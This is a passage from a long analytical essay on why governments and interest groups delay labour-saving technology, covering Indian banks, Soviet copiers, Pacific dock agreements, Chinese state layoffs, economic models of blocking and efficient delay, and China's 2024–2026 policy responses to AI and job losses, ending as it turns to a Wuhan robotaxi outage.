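In India's banks, negotiated settlements slowed computerisation. In September 1983 the banks' association and the main unions agreed on a limited number of accounting machines and computers, with extra pay for the staff who operated them and no dismissals. Settlements in 1987 and 1993 allowed more. The machines made little difference to most customers before the mid-1990s, when new private banks opened with computerised branches and began taking business from the state banks. India's anti-corruption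 commissioner, who thought paper ledgers made fraud easier, then told the state banks to computerise 70% of their business by January 2001. In 2000–01, more than 100,000 of their employees took payments to retire early.

Nobody has convincingly estimated how much harm this delay did. It must have slowed payments and lengthened queues, but state ownership and tight controls on lending also held the banks back. The settlements at least gave clerks nearly two decades to adjust, and many could retire before the work disappeared.

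### Soviet copiers and computers

The Soviet government had little reason to fear unemployment from machines because factories were chronically short of labour and the state guaranteed everyone a job. In 1967 it even let managers at the Shchekino chemical works cut staff and share part of the saved wages among the workers who stayed.

The Soviet government worried that copying machines could spread banned writing. The physicist Vladimir Fridkin built an early Soviet photocopier in 1953, and colleagues came to his institute to copy scientific articles. In David Owen's *Copies in Seconds* (2004), Fridkin recalls that security officials later had the machine destroyed because someone might use it to copy forbidden material. That account rests on his memory, but the later restrictions are not in doubt. Institutions kept their copiers in locked rooms and logged their use, and private citizens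 could not own one. Dissidents instead typed banned books through layers of carbon paper. The interior ministry relaxed the rules in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev had loosened censorship.

The Soviet government restricted copiers even though they saved typists' time, which its planners would normally have welcomed. This is a fairly pure example of the political replacement effect. The restrictions hurt scientists and anyone who wanted to read what the censors had banned.

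Soviet computing is a less clear case. The state spent heavily on computers for defence, and by the 1960s the military had its own networks. In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a civilian network that would link factories to planners in Moscow, but in 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full version. Slava Gerovitch and Benjamin Peters, the two historians who have studied the project most closely, attribute its failure more to rivalry between ministries than to the party's fear of free communication. The finance ministry and the statistical administration both wanted control of the network, and factory managers did not want to give Moscow accurate figures. Glushkov's design would have strengthened central control if it had worked, so fear of losing that control can't be the main reason it failed.

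Fear of uncontrolled information fits personal computers better, because a computer with a printer can be used to publish. But Gorbachev's government made computing a school subject in 1985, though few schools had computers. The Soviet Union had perhaps a few hundred thousand personal computers at the end of the 1980s, compared with tens of millions in the United States. Weak electronics factories and Western export controls explain much of that gap.

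### Buying consent on the Pacific docks

Longshoremen on the US Pacific coast had spent 25 years building up rules that slowed cargo handling. These rules limited the weight of each sling load, set the size of work gangs, and required some cargo to be handled twice. By the late 1950s shipping companies wanted to use forklifts and containers freely. Harry Bridges, the union's leader, concluded that his members would eventually lose the fight and should sell the rules while the companies would still pay for them.

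The union and the employers signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement in October 1960. Employers could bring in machines and drop most of the old rules. In return, they promised not to lay off any fully registered longshoreman and paid about $5 million a year into a fund for the next five and a half years. A man with 25 years of service could retire at 65 with $7,920, or as early as 62 with a monthly payment. If machines reduced the available work, the fund would top up wages to the equivalent of 35 hours a week.

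The fund never had to pay that wage guarantee because trade grew, later helped by military shipments to Vietnam. The economist Paul Hartman, who published the main study of the agreement in 1969, found large gains in productivity. Employers saved far more than they had paid. The guarantees did not cover the "B men", who were only partly registered and did much of the heaviest work.

Several things made this bargain unusually easy. One union controlled who could work on the docks along the entire coast, so both sides knew exactly whom to compensate. Many of the men were near retirement, and the employers who paid for the fund also kept the savings. The peace also depended on growing trade. When containers began moving work inland, the longshoremen struck for 134 days in 1971–72 and won a stronger pay guarantee.

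### China's laid-off state workers

China's leaders allowed job losses on a far larger scale in the late 1990s. Market competition was causing heavy financial losses at state factories, and in 1997 the government decided to keep the strategic ones and let the others merge, shrink or close. Its slogan was "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". Official figures give 25.5 million layoffs from state enterprises between 1998 and 2001. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, over 24 million state-sector jobs had already been lost by the end of 1999, so the two totals evidently start from different years or define a layoff differently. New machines caused few of these losses, so the case is relevant to technological displacement mainly as an extreme test of how many lost jobs a government can survive.

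The losses were heaviest in the industrial north-east. In Shenyang's Tiexi district, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. Many lost benefits as well as wages, because their work units had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare.

In 1998 the government set up re-employment centres, which paid laid-off workers a living allowance and social insurance for up to three years and offered training. It gave tax breaks to firms that hired these workers and to workers who opened small businesses. In 1999 it introduced a minimum income for city residents. It also expanded the universities that year, partly to delay young people's entry into the job market. But the money was often too little or never arrived. Asterisk describes a city official who embezzled subsidies meant for 556 workers.

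Officials reported that 16.8 million of the 25.5 million laid-off workers had found work again by the end of 2001. That figure probably overstates the programme's success, since running a street stall could count as a job. John Giles, Albert Park and Juwei Zhang estimated from survey data that unemployment among permanent city residents rose from 6.1% in 1996 to 11.1% in 2002. New factories were opening in the Pearl River Delta, where Hong Kong investors alone employed about six million people, but their owners wanted young migrants from the countryside. Most of those laid off in the north-east were in their forties and fifties.

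Protests were common. In March 2002 tens of thousands of workers marched in the oil city of Daqing and in Liaoyang, where workers accused managers of looting a bankrupt metal works. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who interviewed workers in the region, found that they usually organised factory by factory and demanded unpaid wages and pensions from local officials. In Liaoyang the authorities paid some of what they owed, tried a few managers for corruption, and imprisoned two protest leaders, one for seven years and the other for four. The protests never became a national movement, and the layoffs continued.

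Economic growth, as well as repression, helped the government through. The economy was growing by 7 to 9% a year on official figures, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. A family in Shenyang could be ruined while most of the country was getting richer. Asterisk argues that many of those left behind came to blame themselves, and that state rhetoric about self-improvement encouraged this.

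### How long the delays lasted, and who paid

| Case | Length of the restriction | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| US machine-hour limits | Under 2 years | Buyers of cloth, and workers on short hours |
| German cigar-machine law | 25 years | Firms that wanted machines, smokers, and taxpayers who funded closures |
| Indian reservation for small firms | 48 years | Buyers, and people whom larger factories would have hired |
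| Indian bank settlements | About 18 years | Bank customers |
| Soviet copier controls | Over 30 years | Scientists and readers |
| Pacific docks | None after 1960 | Shipping employers, out of their savings |
| Chinese state layoffs | None | The laid-off workers |

How long a job-protecting rule lasted had little to do with how long workers needed it. The American limits ended quickly because Congress had set an expiry date and a court intervened. The German and Indian laws had no expiry date, and they protected the owners of small firms as well as their workers, so the owners still had a reason to defend the rules after the original emergency had passed. In Germany, repeal required a payment to the owners.

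The people harmed by the long delays rarely knew it. An Indian who might have found work in a larger garment factory had no way of knowing that limits on machinery had kept it from being built. China's laid-off workers knew what they had lost, and many protested. A government that thinks only about unrest therefore has a reason to prefer the slower, less visible loss, even when it is larger.

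## Theories of when rulers block technology, and when slowing is efficient

India kept protecting its small manufacturers from larger competitors even when this probably reduced employment. Economists usually explain such policies by asking who gains from them and how easily those people can organise. A small factory owner knows what he would lose if the government let a large competitor in. Each of his customers would save only a few rupees, so hardly any of them would campaign for the change.

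### Vested interests

Mokyr built much of his history of technology around owners like this one. He used them to explain "Cardwell's Law", the historian Donald Cardwell's observation that no nation has stayed very inventive for long. In his account, the innovators of one generation own the established businesses of the next, and they want to protect those businesses from newer technology.

Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull modeled the idea mathematically in 1996. People in their model spend their youth learning to run one technology and later vote on whether to allow its successor. If enough voters have invested in the old technology, they reject the new one, and the economy stagnates until the balance of votes changes. The same country can therefore alternate between growth and stagnation.

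Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott proposed a harsher version in 1999. In their model, one group in each industry is the only seller of the labour needed for the current method and dictates how many people must work each machine. A newcomer with a better method must spend heavily to overcome the group's resistance. Parente and Prescott calculated that abolishing such monopolies could roughly triple a poor country's output without more workers or capital. Their estimate depends on every industry having such a group, and it is far above the 3% that economists estimated India would have gained by ending its reservations for small firms.

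Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used data on how technologies spread to look for the effect of lobbying. A lobby can form only where an older technology has owners to defend it, and political institutions explained much of the difference in how countries adopted technologies that had such a predecessor. *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad 2021) reports Comin and Hobijn's estimate that lobbies account for half of the observed variation in diffusion. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred lobbying from a country's institutions.

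### Why not tax the winners?

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that people block a technology when they have power and expect the technology to take it from them. Its main objection to the interest-group account is that a group strong enough to ban a machine, if it expected to keep its power, could presumably allow the machine and tax the gains. People who lose income but have no power can't stop a technology, and the paper gives the Luddites' failure as an example.

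In their first model, a monopolist also controls the government. A rival has a better technology, and the monopolist can either block it or allow it and tax its sales. Suppose the monopolist earns a profit of 100 and demand falls by 2% for every 1% increase in price. If the rival's technology is three times as productive, the most the monopolist can raise by taxing its sales is 150, so a monopolist who is sure of staying in power allows it.

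But if the new technology is only one and a half times as productive, the tax brings in 75. Even a perfectly secure monopolist would then prefer to block it if blocking costs little. The tax raises the price and reduces sales, so some of the gain is lost before he can collect it. In this example, the new technology must be at least twice as productive for the objection to hold. Acemoglu and Robinson state the general condition but concentrate on cases that satisfy it, which makes lost income look less important than it is in their own model.

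They also dismiss the Luddites a little quickly. Machine-breakers with no political power kept the gig mill out of the West Country for more than a decade by frightening manufacturers, without any help from Parliament.

### A model of the frightened ruler

In Acemoglu and Robinson's fuller 2006 model, a ruler lives off taxes on his citizens, whose output is A. A new technology would raise output to αA and costs nothing to adopt. The ruler decides whether to adopt it, and the citizens then decide whether to replace him with a challenger, who would always adopt it.

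Replacing a ruler has a cost, measured as a share of output, that depends partly on luck. The average cost, which is the incumbent's advantage, is μ if he has adopted the technology and γμ if he has blocked it, where γ is at least 1. If γ is 2, adoption halves his advantage. The actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of the average, and it can be negative if the ruler is incompetent enough.

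The citizens do whatever leaves them better off:

- If the ruler adopts, the challenger can't offer them any more output. They keep the ruler as long as replacing him would cost something, which has a probability of ½ + μ.
- If he blocks, the challenger offers them the extra output, α − 1. They keep the ruler only if replacing him would cost more than that, which has a probability of ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

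Adopting also multiplies the ruler's tax revenue by α. He therefore adopts if

α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

where each probability stops at 0 or 1 if the formula would take it further.

Suppose a technology raises output by 10% and halves the ruler's advantage (α = 1.1, γ = 2). The table simplifies the model to one period, in which the ruler compares his chance of survival times his revenue for each option, with current revenue set at 1. In the full model he looks ahead forever, but he makes the same choices because his future revenue is proportional to output either way and the other terms cancel.

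| Incumbent's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival if he adopts | Value of adopting (× 1.1) | Chance of survival, and value, if he blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.4 | Adopts |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.6 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.8 | Blocks |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 1.0 | Blocks |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.0 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.0 | Adopts |

A ruler with no advantage (μ = 0) adopts the technology because citizens would be more likely to remove him if he blocked it. At μ = 0.5 nobody can remove him, so he adopts for the extra revenue. At μ = 0.3 he has no chance of being removed if he blocks but a one-in-five chance if he adopts, and 10% more revenue doesn't make up for that risk. With these numbers, rulers block when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.41.

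The paper also gives a shortcut: rulers block when γ is greater than α + 1.5(α − 1)/μ. This gives the correct lower limit but no upper limit, so it wrongly predicts that the completely secure ruler at μ = 0.5 would also block. The shortcut holds only while both probabilities are below 1, so the full rule is better.

A larger economic gain makes the ruler more willing to adopt. If the technology raised output by 20%, the ruler at μ = 0.3 would score 0.96 for adopting and 0.90 for blocking, so he would adopt. As long as γ stays at 2, no ruler blocks a technology that raises output by more than about 19%. But a technology that changes the economy more will probably also unsettle politics more. If the same 20% improvement cut the ruler's advantage to a third, he would score 1.0 for blocking and 0.96 for adopting, so he would block it again.

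### Why a better technology might weaken a ruler

Whether the ruler in this model blocks a technology depends on γ. If adoption didn't erode his advantage, he would never block, since citizens prefer rulers who make them richer. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest several reasons why adoption might erode it. One is that new industries can enrich people outside the ruling group, who then spend their money on competing for power. Another is that a ruler may have survived because he suits existing conditions, and he can't be sure of suiting new ones.

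Their most interesting suggestion is that a new industry can threaten a ruler by making it harder to predict where unrest will break out, even if he is no less popular overall. A ruler with 1,000 soldiers who knows which two of his ten provinces are rebellious can send 500 to each. If a new industry could make any of the ten rebellious, he can send only 100 to each.

Some rulers also have more to lose. Suppose the ruler facing the 20% improvement collects 100 in taxes and another 100 in rent from land worked by serfs, which new industry won't increase. In a one-period calculation, adopting is worth 0.8 × (120 + 100) = 176 and blocking is worth 0.9 × (100 + 100) = 180, so the ruler blocks, but would have adopted without the rent. This is part of Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation for why the Russian and Austrian monarchies resisted industry more than Britain's landowners did. An educated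 workforce makes blocking less likely, because it increases what the ruler could earn from industry.

The citizens would gain if they could pay the ruler to accept the technology. But the payments he most needs are those due after he loses power, when nothing would force anyone to make them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2019), in *Rents and economic development*, give this as a reason why harmful institutions are so hard to reform. A government could in principle buy out a monopoly that exists only to make money, but this is much harder when the monopoly also keeps somebody in office.

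### Threats from abroad

A ruler can also lose his throne to a foreign enemy. Suppose blocking the 10% improvement would bring a chance q of conquest, and adopting it would remove that danger. For the ruler at μ = 0.3, the value of blocking falls from 1.0 to 1 − q, while adopting is still worth 0.88, so he adopts if q is greater than 0.12.

This simplification overstates how much foreign threats encourage adoption. In the paper, adopting a technology reduces the risk of invasion but doesn't remove it. A country's chance of avoiding invasion rises in proportion to its output, so a 10% improvement multiplies that chance by at most 1.1. For the ruler at μ = 0.3, this raises the relative value of adopting to at most 0.88 × 1.1 = 0.968, which is still below 1.0, so he keeps blocking however strong the enemy is. At μ = 0.2, the same adjustment gives 0.847, compared with 0.8 for blocking, so a serious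 threat does lead that ruler to adopt.

Beyond a certain point in this model, a stronger enemy doesn't change the ruler's choice, because it makes both options more dangerous in the same proportion. The choice depends instead on how much the technology would help in a war. A frightened ruler therefore has good reason to be selective about which technologies to allow. A historian quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson says the Prussian state in the early nineteenth century was attracted only to industry "with military utility".

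North Korea's rulers have been selective in the same way, building nuclear weapons while keeping an economy that leaves most of their people poor. They have faced a hostile neighbour since the 1950s, and income per person in South Korea is now around 20 times as high as in the North, so fear of a foreign enemy doesn't necessarily make a ruler open up the whole economy. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that ignorance explains why the North's rulers keep their economic institutions, since they could watch China abandon similar ones after 1978.

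Allan Dafoe's theory, from a 2015 article on technological determinism, relies on competition rather than on any such calculation by rulers. States that use effective technologies tend to win wars and grow rich, and others copy them or lose to them. Over a long enough period, the technologies that help states compete survive, whatever any particular ruler wanted. Economic competition can have the same effect without an army. Towns that banned the ribbon loom, for example, lost their trade to Basel. The theory applies only where competition is strong, which it wasn't in Tokugawa Japan.

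Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist, argues that governments support new technology when they fear foreign rivals more than domestic opponents, a condition he calls "creative insecurity". The 12% threshold is a small example of the same comparison. Taylor's idea also explains why a foreign threat might fail to produce reform, since the domestic danger can be greater.

### Two centuries of technology adoption

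Milner and Solstad tested a related idea using data on how fast nearly 160 countries increased their use of twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, over about two centuries. They had more than 90,000 observations, and added over 16,000 to the best existing dataset. Adoption came in waves, with many countries taking up many technologies faster at the same time.

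Milner and Solstad asked whether these waves followed the distribution of power between states. Power is concentrated when one or a few countries hold most of the world's military and economic strength. When more countries are close rivals, each has more reason to worry about falling behind. Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technologies faster when power was less concentrated, and that government policies to promote adoption were related to concern about foreign competition. In their *Online Appendix*, they repeat the analysis with different measures of concentration, samples and statistical methods.

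The number of observations makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Concentration has one value for the whole world each year, so the test depends on about 200 yearly values, which mostly change slowly. Anything else that changed worldwide at the same time, such as trade or the cost of transport, could produce a similar pattern.

Causation could also run the other way, because power becomes less concentrated when several countries industrialise at once. *Technological change and international relations* (Drezner, 2019) describes the influence as reciprocal. Milner and Solstad report that changes in concentration have a "temporally causal" effect on adoption, meaning that the changes in concentration come first. That order makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule out a common cause.

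Milner and Solstad try to explain worldwide waves of technology adoption, and they say they don't explain why some countries adopt faster than others. Their results support the idea that rivalry generally speeds up adoption, but can't show that a particular ruler stopped blocking a technology because of a rival.

Stalin's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a ruler adopts new technology because of foreign danger or because he is secure at home. In 1931 he warned that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up, which suggests he was responding to foreign danger. But he had already defeated his main opponents at home, and Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts that a ruler that secure will adopt new technology even without a foreign threat.

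### How well the theories fit the past

#### Britain's landowners

Britain is Acemoglu and Robinson's main example of a secure elite that let industry grow. The House of Lords protected landowners until the early twentieth century, so they could accept factories without fearing for their position. They did not turn against industry even when Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had kept grain prices high, in 1846.

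This fits the model but does little to distinguish it from the interest-group account. Acemoglu and Robinson note that British land rents rose in the first half of the nineteenth century and fell only from the 1870s. Landowners weren't losing income while Parliament supported mechanization, so under either theory they had no reason to object.

The landowners did eventually lose power. In a footnote to their 2002 working paper, Acemoglu and Robinson ask why landowners didn't block industry if they could foresee this. Their answer is that the loss came slowly, through concessions that left the aristocracy in control for about another century. That is plausible, but it means that whether a ruler blocks technology depends on his patience as well as his security.

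#### The Ottoman sultans

The same working paper discusses the Ottoman Empire, a case Acemoglu and Robinson left out of the published version. They argue that sultans were very insecure and were often deposed or killed. This is their reply to the objection that the sultan, as a supposedly absolute ruler, should have been secure enough to adopt any technology.

Selim III is their best example. Under pressure from Russia, he issued regulations in 1792 and 1793 for a "New Order", with a modern army and new taxes to pay for it. In 1807 the established groups united against him, and the empire's chief religious authority issued an opinion that justified removing him. His cousin Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, the old standing infantry, in 1826 before pushing ahead with reform.

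Selim's fall is good evidence that a ruler can lose his throne by modernising, but the model doesn't account for why he lost it. In the model, all citizens gain from the new technology, and they remove the ruler because adoption has made him easier to replace. The Janissaries removed Selim because his new army threatened their jobs and privileges. Here the group with vested interests was also the threat to the ruler, so it makes little sense to treat lost income and lost power as rival explanations.

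#### Elections in America and India

The model predicts that strong political competition leads to adoption, and the nineteenth-century United States fits. Acemoglu and Robinson note that 56% of adult white men voted in the presidential election of 1828, and that governments subsidised transport heavily. But they also describe early America as having plenty of land and an extreme shortage of labour. A voter there who lost his work to a machine had better alternatives than a weaver in Lancashire.

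India is a much worse fit. From 1989 to 2014 no party won a majority in the lower house of parliament, and power changed hands repeatedly. Yet India didn't finish removing products from its protected list until 2015. Politicians competing for votes had little reason to offend the owners and workers of small firms.

The model leaves this out because everyone in it produces the same amount and gains equally from new technology, and nobody loses a job. Where people who would lose from new technology can swing an election, competition may well make blocking more likely. This is a serious limitation for modern democracies, for which Krusell and Ríos-Rull's model of voters with outdated skills is probably a better guide.

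#### Measuring a ruler's security

Nobody has measured μ or γ for any of these rulers, so their values can easily be inferred from the very outcomes the theory is meant to explain. Acemoglu and Robinson describe China's Qing dynasty as insecure because its rulers were Manchu outsiders who spent only about 1–2% of national income. They may be right, but the Qing ruled for more than 260 years, and if they had industrialised early, a historian could have cited that long rule as proof of their security.

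Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the Crimean War has a similar problem. They treat Russia's defeat as an external threat that encouraged reform, but also suggest that it weakened the tsar at home and so reduced μ. In their model, a modest reduction in μ could leave him just as keen to block as before. They call their historical interpretations "speculative" and ask for proper measures of political competition, which seems right. The model is useful for showing how a ruler could sensibly refuse to enrich his country, but it hasn't been shown to predict which rulers will.

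### Acemoglu's later version

In his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), Acemoglu gives lost income a larger role than he and Robinson did in 2000. He imagines a society with a rich, powerful group and a poor one, in which a new technology would increase the total available to both. Two obstacles could keep the powerful group from accepting it.

One obstacle is that the powerful group may have no good way to take a share of the gains. If new firms will earn most of the money and the government can't tax them effectively, the group ends up poorer and resists. Acemoglu calls this the "economic losers" mechanism and adds that organised groups outside government can resist for the same reason. The other obstacle, which he calls the "political losers" mechanism, is that the group could tax the gains now but expects to lose the power to do so later.

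This improves on the earlier claim. It fits both the example of the monopolist who can collect only 75 from a rival and the case of the officials around Shanghai, who became friendlier to silk factories once they found a way to tax the factories' cocoons. It also gives a practical test. If a better tax would persuade a ruler to accept a machine, he is worried about income.

Acemoglu also warns that progress can be slow even when no one blocks it. Innovation requires people to try many different approaches, and a top-down government may prevent this even when it wants new technology. He and two colleagues found that Chinese researchers shift their topics to please the academic leaders who control funding and promotion.

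### When slowing automation is efficient

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a planner who wanted to maximize output would always adopt the new technology, so every refusal is wasteful. This follows from leaving out displaced workers. "Inefficient Automation", by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi (first circulated in the early 2020s), includes them and finds that a government may be right to slow automation even if it cares only about efficiency and has no wish to redistribute income.

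The argument depends on two facts about displaced workers. They need time to find a new occupation, and most can't borrow much against what they'll earn in it. A firm deciding whether to automate considers its costs and future profits, but it has no reason to consider that its former employees will be short of money while they look for new work.

Suppose, in an example not taken from their paper, that a clerk earns $30,000 a year and spends all of it. Automation would cut her income to $20,000 this year while she retrains, then raise it to $41,000 next year in a more productive economy. At an interest rate of 3%, next year's extra $11,000 is worth about $10,700 today, more than the $10,000 she loses. If she could borrow, she would be better off, because she could spend a little over $30,000 in both years.

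But if no bank will lend to her, she has to live on $20,000 this year. Economists often assume that an additional dollar is worth less to someone who already has more, and they commonly measure wellbeing by the logarithm of spending. On that measure, $20,000 followed by $41,000 is worse than $30,000 in both years, so the machine leaves her worse off even though it raises her total income over the two years. A slower rollout would let more clerks retrain or retire before their jobs disappeared.

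Beraja and Zorzi therefore favour slowing automation while workers are moving to new jobs and leaving it alone in the long run. When they fitted their model to data, the best pace was considerably slower than the one firms chose, and slowing automation raised welfare by about 4%. They still found important gains when the government also provided generous social insurance.

Other economists reach related conclusions out of concern for inequality. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles argue for taxing robots while workers who are too old to change occupation are still in the labour force, and for ending the tax once they retire. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimate that the best tax would be only about 1% to 4%. A tax that small would hardly slow a technology that saved firms a third of their costs.

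Acemoglu warns of a different problem, "excessive automation", in which firms give machines tasks that people would do more productively, perhaps because business leaders and researchers have become too attached to replacing workers. He thinks this is a particular danger with AI. Stopping such automation would raise output immediately, whereas Beraja and Zorzi want to delay machines that are better than the workers they replace.

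One objection to delay is that it helps displaced workers indirectly. The clerk needs a loan of about $10,000, and a government that can give her one has much less reason to hold back the machine. Beraja and Zorzi's case for delay is strongest where the government can't easily identify displaced workers or pay them enough. India's planners were in roughly this position in the 1950s.

For a delay to be efficient, it also has to end. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the government lifts its restrictions once workers have moved to other jobs, and no lobby stops it. But Germany's restrictions on cigar machines lasted about 20 years after the shortage of jobs ended. Politicians considering a temporary automation tax should probably write an expiry date into the law, as Congress did with its industrial codes in 1933.

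Foreign competition is a harder problem because Beraja and Zorzi's argument concerns a single economy. A country that slows a technology on its own may lose the jobs it meant to protect, as happened with the ribbon weavers. The efficiency case for delay is much stronger for work that can't easily move abroad, such as threshing wheat or driving a taxi.

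## China's response to AI and jobs, 2024–2026

Chinese officials apparently restricted driverless taxis in 2024. Restricting them had relatively little downside because taxi driving can't move abroad.

### The taxi drivers of Wuhan

Wuhan is the largest fully driverless market for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service run by the internet company Baidu and known in Chinese as "Radish Run". In late June 2024 a taxi company in the city published a letter about its shrinking margins and its drivers' falling incomes. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, by the China analyst Matt Sheehan, points out that most of the letter concerned ride-hailing apps. But readers focused on the passages about robotaxis, which accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" (livelihoods) of drivers. About two weeks later an Apollo Go car hit a jaywalking pedestrian. The pedestrian wasn't seriously hurt,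 but the argument about rice bowls became a top trending topic on Chinese social media.

It is less clear what the drivers did. Ruby Scanlon (2026) writes in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* that they petitioned the city to restrict the service. A Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, describes protests by residents. Someone told Sheehan about a "strike" in which drivers kept booking robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the service stopped working. He found no trace of it online, so it may be a rumour, or censors may have removed the reports.

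Bloomberg adds that regulators froze approvals for several months in late 2024 to calm the public, and resumed issuing permits in early 2025. Scanlon says the freeze covered Baidu's new vehicles and its expansion into more cities. Neither quotes an official order, and Sheehan, who tells the Wuhan story in the most detail, doesn't mention a freeze. It probably happened, and it is the best reported example so far of Chinese regulators blocking an AI product because of anger over jobs. The freeze was brief, like the closure of Guangdong's silk filatures after the weavers' riot of 1881.

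A second example, based on one conversation, is Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform. An industry representative told Scanlon in November 2025 that the company had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles, reportedly under government pressure to protect its millions of couriers.

### Why the leadership started to worry

Sheehan has twice asked roughly a dozen people who inform Chinese AI policy to rank a list of AI risks by how worried they were about each over the coming decade. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven in early 2024 and second in early 2026, when it was almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the rest.

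He calls these surveys "very unscientific". The participants weren't a random sample, they may not have told him what they really thought, and in a group of twelve, a few people changing their minds can greatly alter a ranking. But several influential policy advisers told him separately that the Wuhan affair had made officials take job losses more seriously. Official language also changed. The government's 2024 AI safety framework said vaguely that AI was changing traditional views on employment, while the September 2025 version warned of a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

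Sheehan thinks Chinese leaders had been relaxed about automation because of their experience. Output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and the government survived even the state-sector layoffs of 1998–2001. A 60-year-old official could reasonably conclude that growth would provide for people who lost their jobs. Since the end of the Covid lockdowns, though, many wage earners have had pay cuts and missed promotions, and young people have struggled to find work.

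The unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 who aren't in school reached 18.9% in August 2025, the highest since the statistics bureau began leaving students out of the count. It was still 16.9% in March 2026, and the fall means little because new graduates push the rate up every August. Under the older method, which included students, the rate reached 21.3% in mid-2023, after which the bureau stopped publishing it for several months. Weak hiring by private firms and the property slump explain much of the youth unemployment, and nobody has worked out how much AI adds. *New policies seek to boost employment* (Li, 2026) reports that overall urban unemployment averaged 5.2% in 2025.

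Even so, Scanlon argues that moderate unemployment is dangerous for a government that depends on performance legitimacy, meaning that people accept its rule because living standards keep rising rather than because they elected it. She adds that officials fear strikes, protests and online campaigns, which makes them surprisingly responsive. In field experiments she cites, local governments in China answered 36% of queries from the public, compared with 22% in the United States. Officials have also responded to public anger by restricting an industry, which is much harder than answering queries. In September 2020 a magazine article about the plight of delivery riders caused an outcry. By the following summer, regulators had told the platforms to loosen deadlines that pushed riders to break traffic rules and to keep riders' earnings above the minimum wage.

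On AI and jobs, the leadership worries mostly about unrest. Robotaxis don't help people organise against the Communist Party, so the political replacement effect is weak. Enough new jobs or relief could therefore, in principle, make the technology acceptable.

### AI Plus and its targets

The leadership also badly wants AI. The working-age population is shrinking, consumers are spending little, and firms hope AI will restore the productivity growth that building more factories and property no longer brings. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus, which encourages faster adoption in almost every industry between 2025 and 2035.

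In the Chinese text of AI Plus, the best-known targets are for adoption of "next-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These are devices and software, though Scanlon describes the targets as covering AI adoption across key sectors. Phones with AI assistants would presumably count, so China could get a long way towards the targets without automating many jobs.

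Under the same plan, officials are to strengthen assessments of AI's risks to employment, steer innovation towards uses that create jobs, and reduce the impact on workers. Sheehan at first thought the mention of assessments was an empty phrase. A couple of months later, however, a standards group finished a national standard that includes guidance on assessing how a generative AI product would affect employment. The standard is not yet mandatory, but China's rules on labelling AI-generated content began similarly, with a 2021 requirement that regulators hardly enforced, and had become precise by autumn 2025.

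### When a firm replaces a worker with AI

Chinese workers already had some protection under ordinary labour law. In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicised the case of an employee named Liu, whom a technology company had dismissed after automating the job. The law lets an employer end a contract after a "material change" in the objective circumstances on which it was based, and the company argued that AI was such a change. The arbitrator disagreed, because a material change has to be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, like a natural disaster or a new government policy, and the company had chosen to adopt AI. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000), according to Stephen G. in *China on AI Job Loss*. The bureau added that employers in this position should first consider changing the contract, retraining the worker or offering another post.

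This was an arbitration decision. Scanlon overstates its force by calling it a court ruling and comparing it to binding precedent. A Beijing lawyer told Stephen G. that it would serve as a reference in the capital and might influence arbitrators elsewhere, especially in the north. A court reached the same conclusion about another AI firm in late April 2026.

These rulings make replacement more expensive but don't prohibit it. Under China's Labour Contract Law, a worker who wins can ask for the job back, but the usual outcome is compensation at twice the normal severance rate. A company that expects to save several years' wages might choose to pay. The law also has a separate procedure for layoffs of at least 20 people or a tenth of the staff. "Major technological innovation" is one of the permitted grounds, provided the employer has first tried changing contracts, consulted the workforce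 and reported its plan to the labour authorities. The reasoning in Liu's case doesn't obviously rule out such layoffs.

Firms can also shed workers more quietly by leaving posts empty when people resign, letting short contracts run out, or hiring through labour agencies. Stephen G. reports that they often do this to avoid legal protections. Many people discussing Liu's case on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, thought that few workers would go to arbitration. The process is tedious, and a worker with an arbitration record may find it harder to get hired. One user wrote that his company must hire hundreds of new graduates every year although it has no use for them, and that most have resigned or lost their jobs a year later. Similarly, economists found in 2023 that firms added jobs when they received government subsidies, but that those gains reversed a year later.

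Online comments can't show how common this is, and none of these examples proves that AI caused the losses. A friend told Sheehan that Chinese workers often bring such cases and win. But enforcement depends on local officials who also have to attract business, a conflict the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee identified in her work on Chinese labour protests. These officials have little reason to look for layoffs that nobody complains about.

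### A mass outage and a suspension

On 27 January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy document on AI's effect on employment. The document appeared nine months later, and Wuhan's robotaxis were in the news again during that time.

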